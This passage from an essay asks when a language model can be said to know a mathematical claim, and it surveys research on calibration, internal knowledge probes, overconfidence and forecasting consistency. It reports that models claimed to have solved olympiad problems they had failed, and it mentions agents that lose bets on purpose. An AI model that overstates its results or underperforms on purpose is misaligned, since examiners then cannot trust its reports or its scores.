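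The time allowed matters even more. Shortly before an internal Claude model refuted ETH, it could have given the right answer with enough time to compute. If "would answer" allows that much time, the model already knew that ETH was false, which is as hard to believe of the model as it was of duck_master with a pencil.

Language models give the same answer as experts on P versus NP. Opper's *P=NP is likely to be* records a vote in which all six language models chose "false". One of them, GPT-5.4, called P ≠ NP "the strongest bet" and gave reasons similar to Gasarch's. The vote is no better evidence of credence than a poll of people, and the six answers are not independent evidence because the models learned from largely the same writing.

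Wording can matter more for models than for people. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered questions about celebrities' parents, like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", 79% of the time, but reversed questions, like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", only 33% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result clearly shows that an agent can pass the answering test for a fact under one wording and fail it under another. Unlike factoring 1591, the second question requires no long calculation.

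Such results raise the question of which definition researchers should use when they say that a model knows something. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), by Constanza Fierro and colleagues, works out what the standard philosophical definitions would require of a language model. These include true belief, justified true belief, and the view that knowledge is too basic to define. The paper also reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they preferred and whether models can really know things. Its version of the true-belief definition requires a model to answer correctly and also to believe what follows from the claim. This is a good way to catch a model that has only memorized a sentence. In mathematics, however, it is again a closure requirement, which no model or person that knows the axioms of arithmetic could fully meet. A tester would have to decide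 which consequences are close enough to the claim to count.

*Inside-Out* (2025), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, compared what models say with what they seem to have stored. It defined a model's knowledge of the answer to a question as the fraction of all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the model ranks the correct answer higher. With two correct phrasings and three wrong answers there are six pairs, so a model that ranks the correct answer higher in five of them scores 5/6. The study scored the answers in two ways. The external score used what an observer can see, such as the probability that the model produces an answer. The internal score came from a simple classifier trained to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct.

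In three open-weight models, the internal score was 40% higher on average. For some questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. These models resemble Kate, who had the date of the queen's death in her memory but couldn't recall it in the exam, though panic doesn't explain their failure. A thousand attempts is far more than an ordinary test would allow, so extra tries don't always bring out what an agent has stored.

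The result does not easily repair the behavioural definition, because Gekhman and colleagues had to look inside the models, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary. Some of the skill in picking out right answers may also belong to the classifier they trained. Their questions were about facts that a model has to remember, such as who made a product. Ranking is weaker evidence in arithmetic, because a model could rank 7764941184 above 7764941185 as the product of 384384 and 20201 just by multiplying the last digits. Its internal activity would then reflect that small calculation, not a stored answer.

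### What language models bet

Researchers usually use a language model's stated confidence in place of bets, because the model has no money to lose. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was correct. Large models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice questions and judged their own answers reasonably well on other tasks, including arithmetic.

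Models did worse on harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 benchmark of difficult questions written by experts, about two fifths of them in mathematics, requires models to state their confidence in each answer. Most models of early 2025 got fewer than one in ten right, but they were typically so confident that their calibration errors exceeded 70 percentage points. In *Proof or Bluff?*, also from 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Nearly all of the models scored under 5%, yet they consistently claimed to have solved the problems. Models have since improved enormously at mathematics, so these figures are out of date, but they show that an agent can sound equally sure of good and bad proofs. When it does, an examiner can't use its confidence to determine which results it knows.

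A model may sound sure because its training doesn't penalize overconfidence. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give a point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and that a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This turns the answering test into a betting test. At *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, so answering is like betting at odds of 9 to 1, and duck_master's 40 to 1 corresponds to a penalty of 40 points. The proposal leaves open whether the model is trying to win points, which is the question Flint raised about agents that lose bets on purpose.

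Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested models for Dutch books in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They asked models for the probabilities of future events and then of logically related ones, such as an event and its negation, or two events and their conjunction. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

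That correlation makes consistency useful for questions that no one can settle yet, which in mathematics may stay open for a century. An examiner could ask a model for its credence in SETH, ETH and P ≠ NP, and check that the numbers rise in that order, without knowing which claims are true. Williams's numbers passed this check although ETH was false. A model that fails has missed a consequence of its own views, but one that passes may have either worked out how the claims are related or read Williams's table.
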